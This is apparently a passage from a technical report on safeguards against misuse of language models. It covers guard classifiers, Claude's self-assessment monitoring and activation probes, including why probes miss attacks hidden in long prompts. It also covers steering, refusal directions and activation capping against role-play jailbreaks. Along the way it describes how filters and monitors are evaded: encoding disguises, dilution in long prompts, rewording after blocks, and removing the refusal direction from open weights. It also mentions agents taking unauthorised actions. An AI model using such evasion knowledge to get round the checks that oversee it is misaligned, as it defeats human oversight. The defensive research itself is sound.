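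Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. A company that gives a trained classifier its own policy should check that the classifier follows it, for example by changing the policy and seeing whether the verdicts change too.

### Guard models that a customer can run

Companies that lack the data or staff to train a classifier can download a guard model, a language model already trained to judge prompts and responses. Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023, built on the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, or weights. The third generation was built on Llama 3.1 8B, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Google's ShieldGemma came in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

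*Opir* (2026) describes PolyGuard, a filter whose training data covers 17 languages. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in September 2025 (Qwen, 2025). It can check a response as it streams, and it gives both the level of risk and the type of harm.

Some newer guard models are much smaller. GLiGuard has about 300 million parameters. Most guard models write their verdict as text, one token at a time, but GLiGuard classifies the whole input directly, which takes much less compute. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that the model came within 1.7 points of the best competitor's F1 score on prompts (F1 combines precision and recall). The competitors were 23 to 90 times larger. A good F1 on a benchmark may not carry over to real traffic, where harmful prompts are much rarer.

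Customers can also now write their own policies. Mistral AI's Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and can judge images as well as text. According to *Mistral met en open source Shieldstral*, users describe what they want to detect as a question in ordinary language instead of choosing from a fixed list of harms, and the model runs on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* reports that it outperforms models up to seven times its size.

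Developers can build these filters without the cooperation of the company that provides the main model. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) shows developers how to run Shieldstral on their own hardware, with one check before the prompt reaches the main model and another before the response reaches the user. Each check has its own threshold, which the developer sets through testing.

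A customer may also be able to write a narrower policy than the model's provider could. A bank's customer-service assistant has no reason to discuss laboratory methods, so the bank can block the whole subject. A provider that also serves universities has to distinguish dangerous chemistry from coursework.

### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

BELLS also found that models often answered requests they would themselves call harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response contradicted its own judgement of the prompt about 30% of the time, including cases where it refused something it had called harmless. For Mistral Large and Grok-2, this happened on more than half of prompts. So asking a model about a conversation can reveal misuse that its refusals did not stop. However, having a large model read everything a second time could roughly double the computing bill.

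*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Anthropic that avoids most of that cost by having Claude assess each conversation right after responding. The service adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation. The user never sees the instruction or the assessment.

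The method takes little extra compute because of the KV cache. As a model processes a conversation, the service stores some of the numbers that each layer computes for every token, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. When Claude finishes its answer, the whole conversation is still in the cache, so the model only has to process the new instruction and write a few tokens. A separate classifier would have to read the entire conversation, along with its policy.

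On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted to act as a classifier, had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the stronger model had rated high priority. Both figures are at a 1% false-alarm rate. They measure agreement between the two models, so they don't account for any misuse that both models missed.

A Chinese news article about the system, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that self-assessment added less than 2% to the compute needed to run the model, and that its performance depended heavily on the model's ability. In a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at a 1% false-alarm rate.

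Claude learned the task by imitating assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching that model's judgements. Claude is therefore likely to miss whatever Mythos Preview misses. But the training did generalise. When Anthropic left out all examples of cyberattacks or fraud, Claude still caught almost as many cases of them.

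Self-assessment reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% when used to block attacks as they happened, because attackers could see which messages it blocked and reword them. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where attackers get no feedback. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation and reports accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team.

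Grouping conversations by account makes a 1% false-alarm rate much easier to tolerate. If false alarms were independent, an account with ten harmless conversations in a day would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of three or more false alarms. An account with ten harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of being caught, would almost certainly have at least three caught. In practice, false alarms are not independent, because a professional software security tester will keep triggering the same ones. Anthropic can address this by adding a note to the instruction about which testing a customer has permission to do.

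The system has found misuse that other safeguards missed. According to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic reported them to the organisation that partners with US authorities on such cases. In September it led Anthropic to a group using Claude to automate romance scams.

Self-assessment takes text as input and produces text, but only the developer or another host of the model has the KV cache needed to run it with this little computation. An API customer could send the conversation back with a similar question, but would have to pay for the model to read it all again, possibly at a discount for repeated text. A company hosting an open-weight model has the cache, but might have to train the model to make reliable assessments.

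### What text filters miss

Some harm depends on who is asking. The same request for code that recognises faces across many cameras could come from an airport that wants to find lost children or a government that wants to track its critics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes cases involving commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and surveillance systems built to monitor dissidents. A probe has much the same difficulty as a text filter, because the model's only information about the user comes from the text. Identity checks and account history can help, and an API customer may know its users far better than the model's provider does.

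Harm can also be spread over many messages that each look innocent. A filter that reads the whole conversation may notice the pattern, but it will miss one that runs across several conversations or accounts. Finding such patterns requires stored records, which some customers do not want the provider to keep. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi notes that anyone who uses Fable 5 has to let Anthropic retain data for 30 days. In November 2026 Anthropic began a public beta of a tool for customers whose data it does not retain. The tool looks for misuse across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

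Finally, users can disguise what they mean. On BELLS, LLM Guard did well against some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none of the prompts that were disguised only by changing how the text was encoded. A disguise works when the main model can decode it and the filter can't, which puts small filters at a disadvantage. Filtering the response gives another chance to catch the misuse, unless the response is disguised too. But a model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can give a useful answer, so its activations may contain the meaning that the filter missed.

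## Training a probe on a model's activations

To read meaning from a model's activations, a developer trains a probe on activations from labelled text, then decides how to combine the token scores into one and where to set the threshold. When the model changes, the developer has to do most of this again.

Merging the scores well is difficult. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two standard designs did reasonably well on short prompts but missed 88% and 99% of such requests when they were placed inside very long prompts.

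A developer could try using individual neurons, the single units inside a layer, as detectors instead of training a probe. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, choosing neurons partly by looking at the passages that activated them most. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

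### Collecting labelled conversations

Labels can come from experts or from another language model. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks for the Gemini probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to label conversations as high-stakes or low-stakes. People who checked the labels agreed with them 86.7% of the time and with each other only 77.6% of the time. The labels were about as good as human ones, but labels of that quality still limit what a test can show, because a perfect probe would score only 90% on a test set with a tenth of its labels wrong.

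A probe, like a text filter, can learn to flag a whole subject if it is trained without suitable harmless examples. Kramár and colleagues included hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking the model to explain a famous data breach or check code for weaknesses.

Their training set had only 3,175 examples, while Reflection AI used about a million labelled passages for its cyber-misuse probe. A small set can be enough because the model has already largely interpreted the text. But a simple probe on a vector of 8,000 numbers has about 8,000 weights, more than the number of examples, so it could fit the training data by chance. The developer needs separate test data to check for this.

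Harmful examples are often scarce. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. When they had very few examples of what they wanted to detect, adding many ordinary examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. A developer with ten examples of a new kind of misuse probably shouldn't discard harmless examples to balance them, though misuse may be harder to learn than spam.

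### Saving the activations

The developer keeps the model's weights fixed so that the probe learns from the same activations the live service will produce. Each example yields one vector per token at the chosen layer. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model, and McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. A common explanation for choosing a middle layer is that early layers mostly represent individual words, while the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. A developer can also train probes on several layers and keep the probe that does best on validation data.

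Storage is manageable for short text. In a hypothetical model with 8,000 activations per layer, stored at two bytes each, one token's activations at one layer take up 16 kilobytes. If the 3,175 examples averaged 500 tokens, their activations at that layer would fill about 25 gigabytes. The developer can save them once and train many probes without running the model again. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs this way from 100 random starting points.

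Anthropic's newer probes use many layers, which makes saving activations less practical. Activations from 60 layers would take up about 1.5 terabytes for the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recomputing the activations during training rather than saving them.

### Fitting a linear probe

The simplest design is the linear probe. If *x*ⱼ is the vector for token *j* and the text has *n* tokens, the probe's score for the text is

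*s* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*ⱼ

Here *w* is a list of learned weights, one for each activation in the vector. To score token *j*, the probe computes *w*·*x*ⱼ, multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. It then averages the scores of all the tokens. Geometrically, *w* is a direction, and a token scores highly when its vector points that way.

The next step turns the score into an estimated probability that the text is harmful:

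*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s* + *b*))

The learned number *b* shifts every score by the same amount. If *b* is zero, a score of 4 gives a probability of 98%, a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of −1 gives 27%.

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the binary cross-entropy, the same penalty that Anthropic used for its text filters. With a label *y* of 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text, the penalty for one example is

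BCE(*y*, *p*) = −*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

If the text is harmful, the penalty is 0.11 when the probe estimates a 90% chance of harm and 4.6 when it estimates 1%. Confident mistakes therefore have the largest effect on the weights. Kramár and colleagues added up the penalty over the whole training set and adjusted the weights 1,000 times.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI recommend "prompted probing" when a service has computing power to spare. This method gives the model a written instruction about what to look for, then probes the resulting activations. It needed fewer training examples and worked well on new kinds of data, but the model has to process the extra words.

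Tillman and Mossing found that, for services without that spare capacity, probes did better on features from a sparse autoencoder than on the raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that converts each vector into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The developer has to train one for its model or find an existing one.

### Why averaging fails on long prompts

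Suppose that a prompt has 100,000 tokens, and that 50 consecutive tokens contain a harmful request. The probe gives each of those 50 a score of 4 and every other token a score of −1. The average is

(50 × 4 − 99,950 × 1) / 100,000 = −0.9975

A completely harmless prompt would score −1, so the harmful request barely changes the score, and no practical threshold could separate the two prompts.

The same request is easy to catch in a short prompt. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the average is 1.5. With a threshold of 0, the probe catches the request only in prompts shorter than 250 tokens. A malicious user would need no special skill to benefit from this, because people routinely paste long documents and codebases into prompts.

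One remedy is to score short stretches of the prompt and keep the highest score. In the example, the highest-scoring window of ten tokens lies entirely within the harmful request and scores 4, however long the rest of the prompt is. The probe designs below differ mainly in how they do this.

### Moving averages

The simplest version would keep the score of the single highest token, but then one odd token could flag a whole prompt. Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) proposed smoothing the scores first with a moving average:

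*e*ⱼ = *α*(*w*·*x*ⱼ) + (1 − *α*)*e*ⱼ₋₁

The average starts at zero, and the final score is the highest value that *e*ⱼ reaches. The number *α* sets how quickly the average responds to new tokens. Anthropic and Google both used 0.5, which gives half the weight to each new token and half to everything before it.

If the tokens so far have all scored −1, a single token scoring 4 raises the moving average to 1.5. A second raises it to 2.75 and a third to 3.375. With a threshold of 3, one or two such tokens do not trigger the probe, but three in a row do. This design takes hardly any extra work because the developer can train an ordinary linear probe and add the moving average afterwards.

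An exponential moving average with *α* = 0.5 gives the latest three tokens 87.5% of the weight. If the random errors in token scores were independent, this smoothing would reduce their typical size by a factor of about 1.7, while a simple average over ten tokens would reduce it by a factor of about 3.2. Errors in neighbouring tokens are usually related, so the real reductions are smaller, but longer windows should still cause fewer false alarms.

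### Attention probes

Another approach is to let the probe learn which tokens deserve the most weight. An attention probe computes a weighted average:

*s* = Σ *a*ⱼ(*v*·*h*ⱼ) / Σ *a*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*h*ⱼ)

In Google's version, *h*ⱼ is the output of a small neural network, with two layers of 100 units, applied to the token's vector. The learned vector *v* scores how harmful the token looks, and *q* determines how much the token counts, so words in a prompt that name a target can count for far more than "the" and "please". A probe can have several heads, each with its own *q* and *v*, and it adds up their results.

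Attention probes take little compute to run on a response as the model writes it. For each head, the service keeps running totals of the numerator and denominator of the attention-weighted average. It updates both with each new token, so the work per token does not grow with the length of the text.

Attention probes do well on short text. They were one of the two best methods that McKenzie and colleagues tried, along with a related method that gives more weight to tokens that strongly match a learned concept. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on the small open model Gemma 2 9B, using standard datasets where the test examples resembled the training examples, and attention probes were again among the best.

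Long prompts can still overwhelm them. In the 100,000-token example, if each harmful token counted 148 times as much as each harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens would still receive only about 7% of the total weight, because there are so many harmless ones, and the score would be −0.65. In a 500-token prompt, they would receive 94% of the weight and the score would be 3.7. A probe trained only on short prompts doesn't need to weight harmful tokens more heavily than this, since this weighting already gives the right answer.

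### Maximums and rolling windows

Kramár and colleagues fixed the dilution in two ways. The design they call MultiMax replaces each head's weighted average with a maximum:

*s* = Σ maxⱼ(*v*·*h*ⱼ)

The sum runs over the heads. Each head finds its own highest-scoring token, and no amount of harmless text can lower that score.

Their other design, which they chose for most of their later experiments, keeps the weighted average but applies it to ten tokens at a time. For the window that ends at token *t*, the score is

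*r*ₜ = Σ *a*ⱼ(*v*·*h*ⱼ) / Σ *a*ⱼ

where both sums run from *j* = *t* − 9 to *t*. The final score is the highest *r*ₜ in the text. McKenzie and colleagues had already taken the maximum over plain averages of short windows, and Kramár and colleagues added the attention weights. One strange token has less influence than it would under MultiMax, unless the probe gives it most of the weight in its window. Text outside the window has no influence at all.

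### What taking a maximum costs

Every additional window is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose that a harmless window has a one in a million chance of scoring above the threshold. A harmless prompt of 100,000 tokens contains almost 100,000 windows of ten tokens. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

The chance of at least one false alarm would be 0.1% at 1,000 tokens and 59% at 900,000. Real windows overlap, so false alarms tend to cluster, and the proportion of prompts with at least one would be lower than calculated here, though it still rises with length.

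A developer can raise the threshold to compensate. Bringing the chance of a false alarm down to 0.1% for a 100,000-token prompt would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 100 million per window. That higher threshold would also miss more real attacks, including those in short prompts, where false alarms were never a problem. Using a higher threshold for longer prompts would avoid some of this loss, but a malicious user could then lengthen a prompt to raise the threshold.

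### Choosing the threshold

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for each probe that gave the lowest weighted average error on the validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 to the miss rate on attacks and 2 to the false-alarm rate on hard negatives. They gave ordinary prompts the largest weight because these make up nearly all real traffic, while an occasional false alarm about a security question seemed acceptable.

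The validation data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so just two of the weights affected the threshold. Imagine two candidate thresholds. The stricter one flags 1% of ordinary prompts and misses 8% of attacks, while the looser one flags 0.1% and misses 20%. Their weighted errors are

- strict: (50 × 1% + 5 × 8%) / 55 = 1.6%
- loose: (50 × 0.1% + 5 × 20%) / 55 = 1.9%

The stricter threshold has the lower error when misses have a weight of 5. If they had a weight of 1, the looser threshold would have the lower error, at 0.5% compared with 1.1%.

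Kramár and colleagues began with a weight of 1 but changed it because the probes missed too many attacks. With the original weight, the rolling-window design missed 10% of long attacks and flagged 0.4% of long harmless prompts. With the new one, it missed 3% and flagged 1.2%. The choice between the weights is not purely technical, because a company that only logs its flags can accept more false alarms than one that blocks every request it flags.

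### Results on Gemini

No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the researchers deliberately made the sets differ. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google service, and the ordinary validation and test prompts came from another. None of the ordinary validation prompts were about coding, but all of the ordinary test prompts were. Only the test set contained long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

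The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by combining a real coding request with code from public repositories. They made the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks from the test because the underlying requests also appeared in the training data.

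| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

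As expected from the arithmetic, the plain average and plain attention miss nearly every long attack but rarely flag a harmless prompt. The moving average flags too many harmless prompts, including 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so a service could hardly use it to block requests at the threshold these researchers chose.

A probe that takes a maximum can fail badly on long prompts. The version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged only 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of long ones, so a developer who tested it only on short prompts would have missed the problem.

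The rolling-window probe offers the best compromise among the designs in the table that were trained only on short prompts. The miss rates of most of the probes match whole numbers out of 231 attacks, a sample small enough to leave the exact figures uncertain. If that total is right, the rolling-window probe missed seven attacks and the plain attention probe missed 203. Chance could have changed the first number by a few, but the difference between the two is far too large to be due to chance.

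The probe's design mattered much more than its random starting point. Using validation data to pick the best of 100 starting points typically lowered the weighted test error by 0.3 percentage points. Moving from the linear average to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points.

The probe that solved the long-prompt problem still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. It also flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives. These probes read only prompts, so a service could still detect misuse in the response. In production, Google can pass doubtful cases to a language model, which made fewer errors overall in the study than the probe alone.

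The long attacks in the test also consisted of one short harmful request surrounded by unrelated code. In a real conversation, a user might spread the harmful part over thousands of tokens, so that no ten-token window looks alarming. The table gives little evidence about such cases.

### Training with the rule that the service will use

A developer can change how a trained probe merges scores, but the probe may then flag many harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe with its usual weighted average, then replaced the average with a maximum. The resulting probe flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, compared with 7.8% for MultiMax probes trained with the maximum from the start.

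This is probably because training on an average only requires the average to be correct. A harmless text can contain a few tokens with very high scores if the other tokens have low scores or receive most of the weight. Those high scores cause few errors until someone replaces the average with a maximum.

Training on the maximum alone has its own drawback, because each example then teaches the probe about only one token per head. Cunningham and colleagues use a compromise for Anthropic's newer probes. They first average the token scores over a short sliding window and then weight the penalty at each position by how high the smoothed score is:

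*L* = Σ *g*ₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), where *g*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ₜ)

Here *z*ₜ is the smoothed score at token *t* and *p*ₜ is the probability computed from it. Positions with high scores count the most, but the others still contribute.

Giving more weight to the parts of a response that the probe scores highest helps with both harmful and harmless examples. A harmful response may begin with an ordinary greeting, and equal weights would push the probe to score that greeting as harmful. With the weighted penalty, the greeting gets little weight once the probe gives the harmful part a high score. In a harmless response, the highest-scoring stretch is the most likely to cause a false alarm, and it receives most of the correction.

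### The cost of training on long prompts

The last row of the table suggests a simpler solution, which is to train a plain attention probe on data that includes long prompts. That probe's weighted test error was 2.4%, compared with 2.6% for the rolling-window probe, a difference too small to mean much given the study's uncertainty.

But training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. In the hypothetical model with 16 kilobytes of activations per token, the activations for a million-token prompt take up 16 gigabytes, so two such prompts would need more space than the entire training set of short prompts. The activations no longer fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, and the software has to keep moving them in and out. To make training run stably, Google's engineers had to build a data-loading system that used the chips about five times as efficiently.

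A 22-fold increase may be practical for one final training run because the probe is tiny, but it is much harder to justify while a developer is still comparing designs. Google also used AlphaEvolve to search for better probes. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search tried about 2,500 designs, and a 22-fold increase for each would have been a serious burden.

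AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and produced designs that resemble MultiMax. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts, about as good as the researchers' own design. The search used some long prompts to score candidates, but not to train them. Testing on a few long prompts takes much less compute than training on many, and would have been enough to expose the failures in the table.

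### How a probe fails without anyone noticing

People can't check a probe's result by reading the vector of 8,000 numbers it scored, the way they can check a text filter by reading a message it passed. A probe returns a score for any vector of the right length, even one from a model it wasn't trained on, so a useless probe looks the same as a working one that has found nothing wrong.

Changes in traffic can cause this. For example, a company might launch a chat service with the plain attention probe and later start accepting whole code repositories. Based on the results on Gemini, the probe would miss almost nine in ten attacks in the new prompts. It would also raise hardly any false alarms, so customers wouldn't complain, and the company might take the low number of flags as a good sign.

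An update to the model can do the same damage, because the new model may represent a harmful request with a different pattern of activations. Suppose the pattern rotates by 60 degrees relative to the probe's direction *w*. The part of the score that comes from the harmful pattern then falls by half, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. If that part was 5 points, a harmful token's score drops from 4 to 1.5, while harmless tokens still score about −1. With a threshold of 3, the probe no longer flags harmful tokens, and its false-alarm rate does not rise.

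Small updates may have much less effect, so the developer has to measure how much worse the probe performs. The most direct method is to run a fixed set of labelled text through the new model before release and compare the probe's recall and false-alarm rate with the old figures. The set should cover every kind of traffic the service accepts, and the developer should calculate results for long prompts separately. If the set has 200 harmful prompts and the true recall is 90%, the measured recall will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a fall to 80% but not a fall to 88%.

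If the probe has deteriorated, the developer needs to retrain it on new activations, which they can get by running the same labelled text through the new model. Running 1.6 million tokens of short examples would take about two minutes at the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking, so retraining a probe on short text is quick enough to do for every release. The developer then has to set the threshold again, because scores from different probes are not on the same scale.

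Tests before release do not catch mistakes in the live service, such as reading the wrong layer or skipping tokens when the system is busy. The operator can find these by regularly sending known harmful prompts through the live service from a test account and checking that the flags arrive. Such a test could also have revealed the setting that switched off blocking and logging for some of Anthropic's conversations.

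The operator can also track the daily distribution of scores, broken down by product and prompt length. This needs no labels and quickly reveals a new kind of traffic or a change that moves all the scores. It would miss the 60-degree rotation, though, because nearly all the traffic is harmless prompts, and their scores would not change.

Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations will find few missed attacks because harmful requests are so rare. If 10 in every 100,000 are harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one. Conversations that scored just below the threshold are a better place to look, as long as the probe still works well enough to rank them. Accounts that the company banned because of other evidence are better still, because they contain real misuse that was found without the probe, and the company can check how much of it the probe flagged.

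OpenAI monitors its own AI agents for unauthorised actions with a system whose first layer is activation probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes testing this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Tests on recorded incidents show whether the monitors would catch a known problem again, while audits can find problems that nobody thought to simulate.

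If a new model fails these checks, the company can delay the release until it has a working probe, or rely on a text filter in the meantime. The filter may also need testing if the new model writes differently.

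## Changing a model's representations: steering and circuit breakers

A probe only reads a model's activations, so the service still has to block or review whatever the probe flags. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, and a circuit breaker changes them through training beforehand, so that the model is less likely to write a harmful answer.

### Finding a direction and adding it

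*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) builds on earlier experiments by others to describe a general method for steering. Representation engineering means reading and changing a model's representations, the patterns of activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty or harm.

The method starts with pairs of prompts that differ in the concept of interest. To find a direction for harmfulness in Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chat model, the researchers paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 harmless ones. They ran each prompt through the model, recorded its vector at the last token and took the difference between the two vectors in each pair.

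Suppose each vector has only two activations. Two harmful prompts give (5, 2) and (6, 4), and their harmless partners give (1, 2) and (2, 4). Both differences are (4, 0). The second activation, which might reflect the topic, is the same for both prompts in each pair, so it cancels out. Scaling the difference to a length of 1 gives the direction *v* = (1, 0). Real differences vary more from pair to pair, so the researchers usually took the direction that accounted for most of the variation among them. In one of their comparisons, subtracting the average of one group from the average of the other worked best.

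A developer can use *v* as a signal by computing *R*·*v* for a new vector *R*, as a linear probe does. In Vicuna, this signal separated harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy, even when jailbreaks got the model to answer. The model therefore still represented the jailbroken requests as harmful while complying with them.

To steer the model, the host adds a multiple of the direction to the activations:

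*R*′ = *R* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the steering, and a negative *α* reverses its direction. With *α* = 3, a harmless prompt at (1, 3) moves to (4, 3), and the later layers process it more like a harmful one. Steering adds very little computation. In a model with 8,000 activations per layer, steering one layer takes 8,000 additions per token, while a model with 70 billion weights needs over 100 billion operations to process that token.

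The more serious cost is the effect on harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction to every prompt makes the model more suspicious of all of them. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried a conditional version:

*R*′ = *R* + sign(*R*·*v*) *v*

The sign is +1 or −1, so a vector that already points towards harmfulness moves further in that direction, and any other vector moves away from harmfulness. Both versions were tested on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful.

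| Steering of Vicuna-13B | Harmless requests followed, no jailbreak | Harmful requests refused, no jailbreak | Refused with a manual jailbreak | Refused with an automated jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99% | 65% | 16% |
| Same push for every prompt | 86% | 99% | 78% | 81% |
| Conditional push | 88% | 99% | 84% | 83% |

Steering made the model much more resistant to the automated jailbreak, but even the conditional version refused six more of every 100 harmless requests, an increase that few general-purpose services could accept.

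In another of their experiments, one method found directions that predicted a concept accurately, but strengthening or weakening them barely changed the model's behaviour. So a developer who already has a good linear probe can't assume that adding its weights to the activations will steer the model.

### The direction associated with refusal

Instead of making requests look more harmful to the model, a host can steer towards refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each one, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

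*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)

They computed this difference at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction, then used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose the most effective difference.

Adding *r* at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B normally lists the benefits of yoga when asked, but with *r* added it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Refusal training had evidently produced a mechanism that one change could switch on for any request.

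Arditi and colleagues showed that someone who can alter a model's internals can also use the direction to stop most refusals, with little effect on the model's other abilities. Other directions can have a similar effect. When Zou and colleagues steered a chat version of Llama 2 towards happiness, the share of 500 harmful instructions that it followed rose from 0% to 100%. Customers who only have API access cannot steer the model, so this is mainly a concern once a developer publishes the weights.

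*Minionese* (2026) describes later research that found more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, which matches the earlier result on Vicuna. A safeguard that responds to the harmfulness signal may therefore catch attacks that refusal training misses.

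*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of unclear ones and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. These types have different directions, but steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A developer is therefore unlikely to avoid the trade-off by picking a different refusal direction.

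### Limiting drift along the Assistant Axis

A host can reduce side effects by steering only when the activations leave their normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) does this with a direction that reflects how far a model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. Many jailbreaks ask a model to play a character who would agree to a harmful request, so keeping the model in its usual role should make them less effective.

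To find the direction, the researchers had models answer 240 questions while playing 275 characters, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. They averaged the activations over each character's answers. They then subtracted the average for all the characters the model had fully adopted from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result, which they call the Assistant Axis, served a similar purpose in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

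Models can drift along this axis without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it when the simulated user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. A model that had moved further away in one turn was more likely to answer a harmful question in the next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The link is only moderate because many characters far from the assistant are harmless. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

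The safeguard, activation capping, sets a minimum for how far the activations point towards the assistant end:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the vector at one layer, *v* is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and *τ* is the minimum allowed value of *h*·*v*. Suppose *τ* is 2. If *h*·*v* is 3, the smaller of 3 − 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If *h*·*v* is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5*v*, which raises *h*·*v* to 2. The rest of the vector stays the same.

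The researchers set *τ* at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded, which was close to the average for the ordinary assistant. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Tests of the caps used 1,100 jailbreaks that gave the model a character to play. Without steering, such jailbreaks drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama. Overall performance did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

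That is a much better trade-off than Vicuna's in 2023, but after a 60% cut, a model that had answered 75% of these jailbreaks would still answer about 30%. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum by trying many combinations on these tests, so the effect on new jailbreaks could be smaller. There is also no obvious reason capping would help when someone asks for something harmful without moving the model out of its usual role.

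### Caps set in English

A cap that works well in English may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886, so random variation cannot explain most of the gap between Swahili and English.

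The model's ordinary answers also fell at different points along the axis in different languages. English was the only language in which the average ordinary answer was above the English minimum. In the other 30, the cap would alter the model's activations even during ordinary answers, generally most in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not measure whether this makes the answers worse, but a host that serves many languages would need to check, and would probably need to set a separate minimum for each one.

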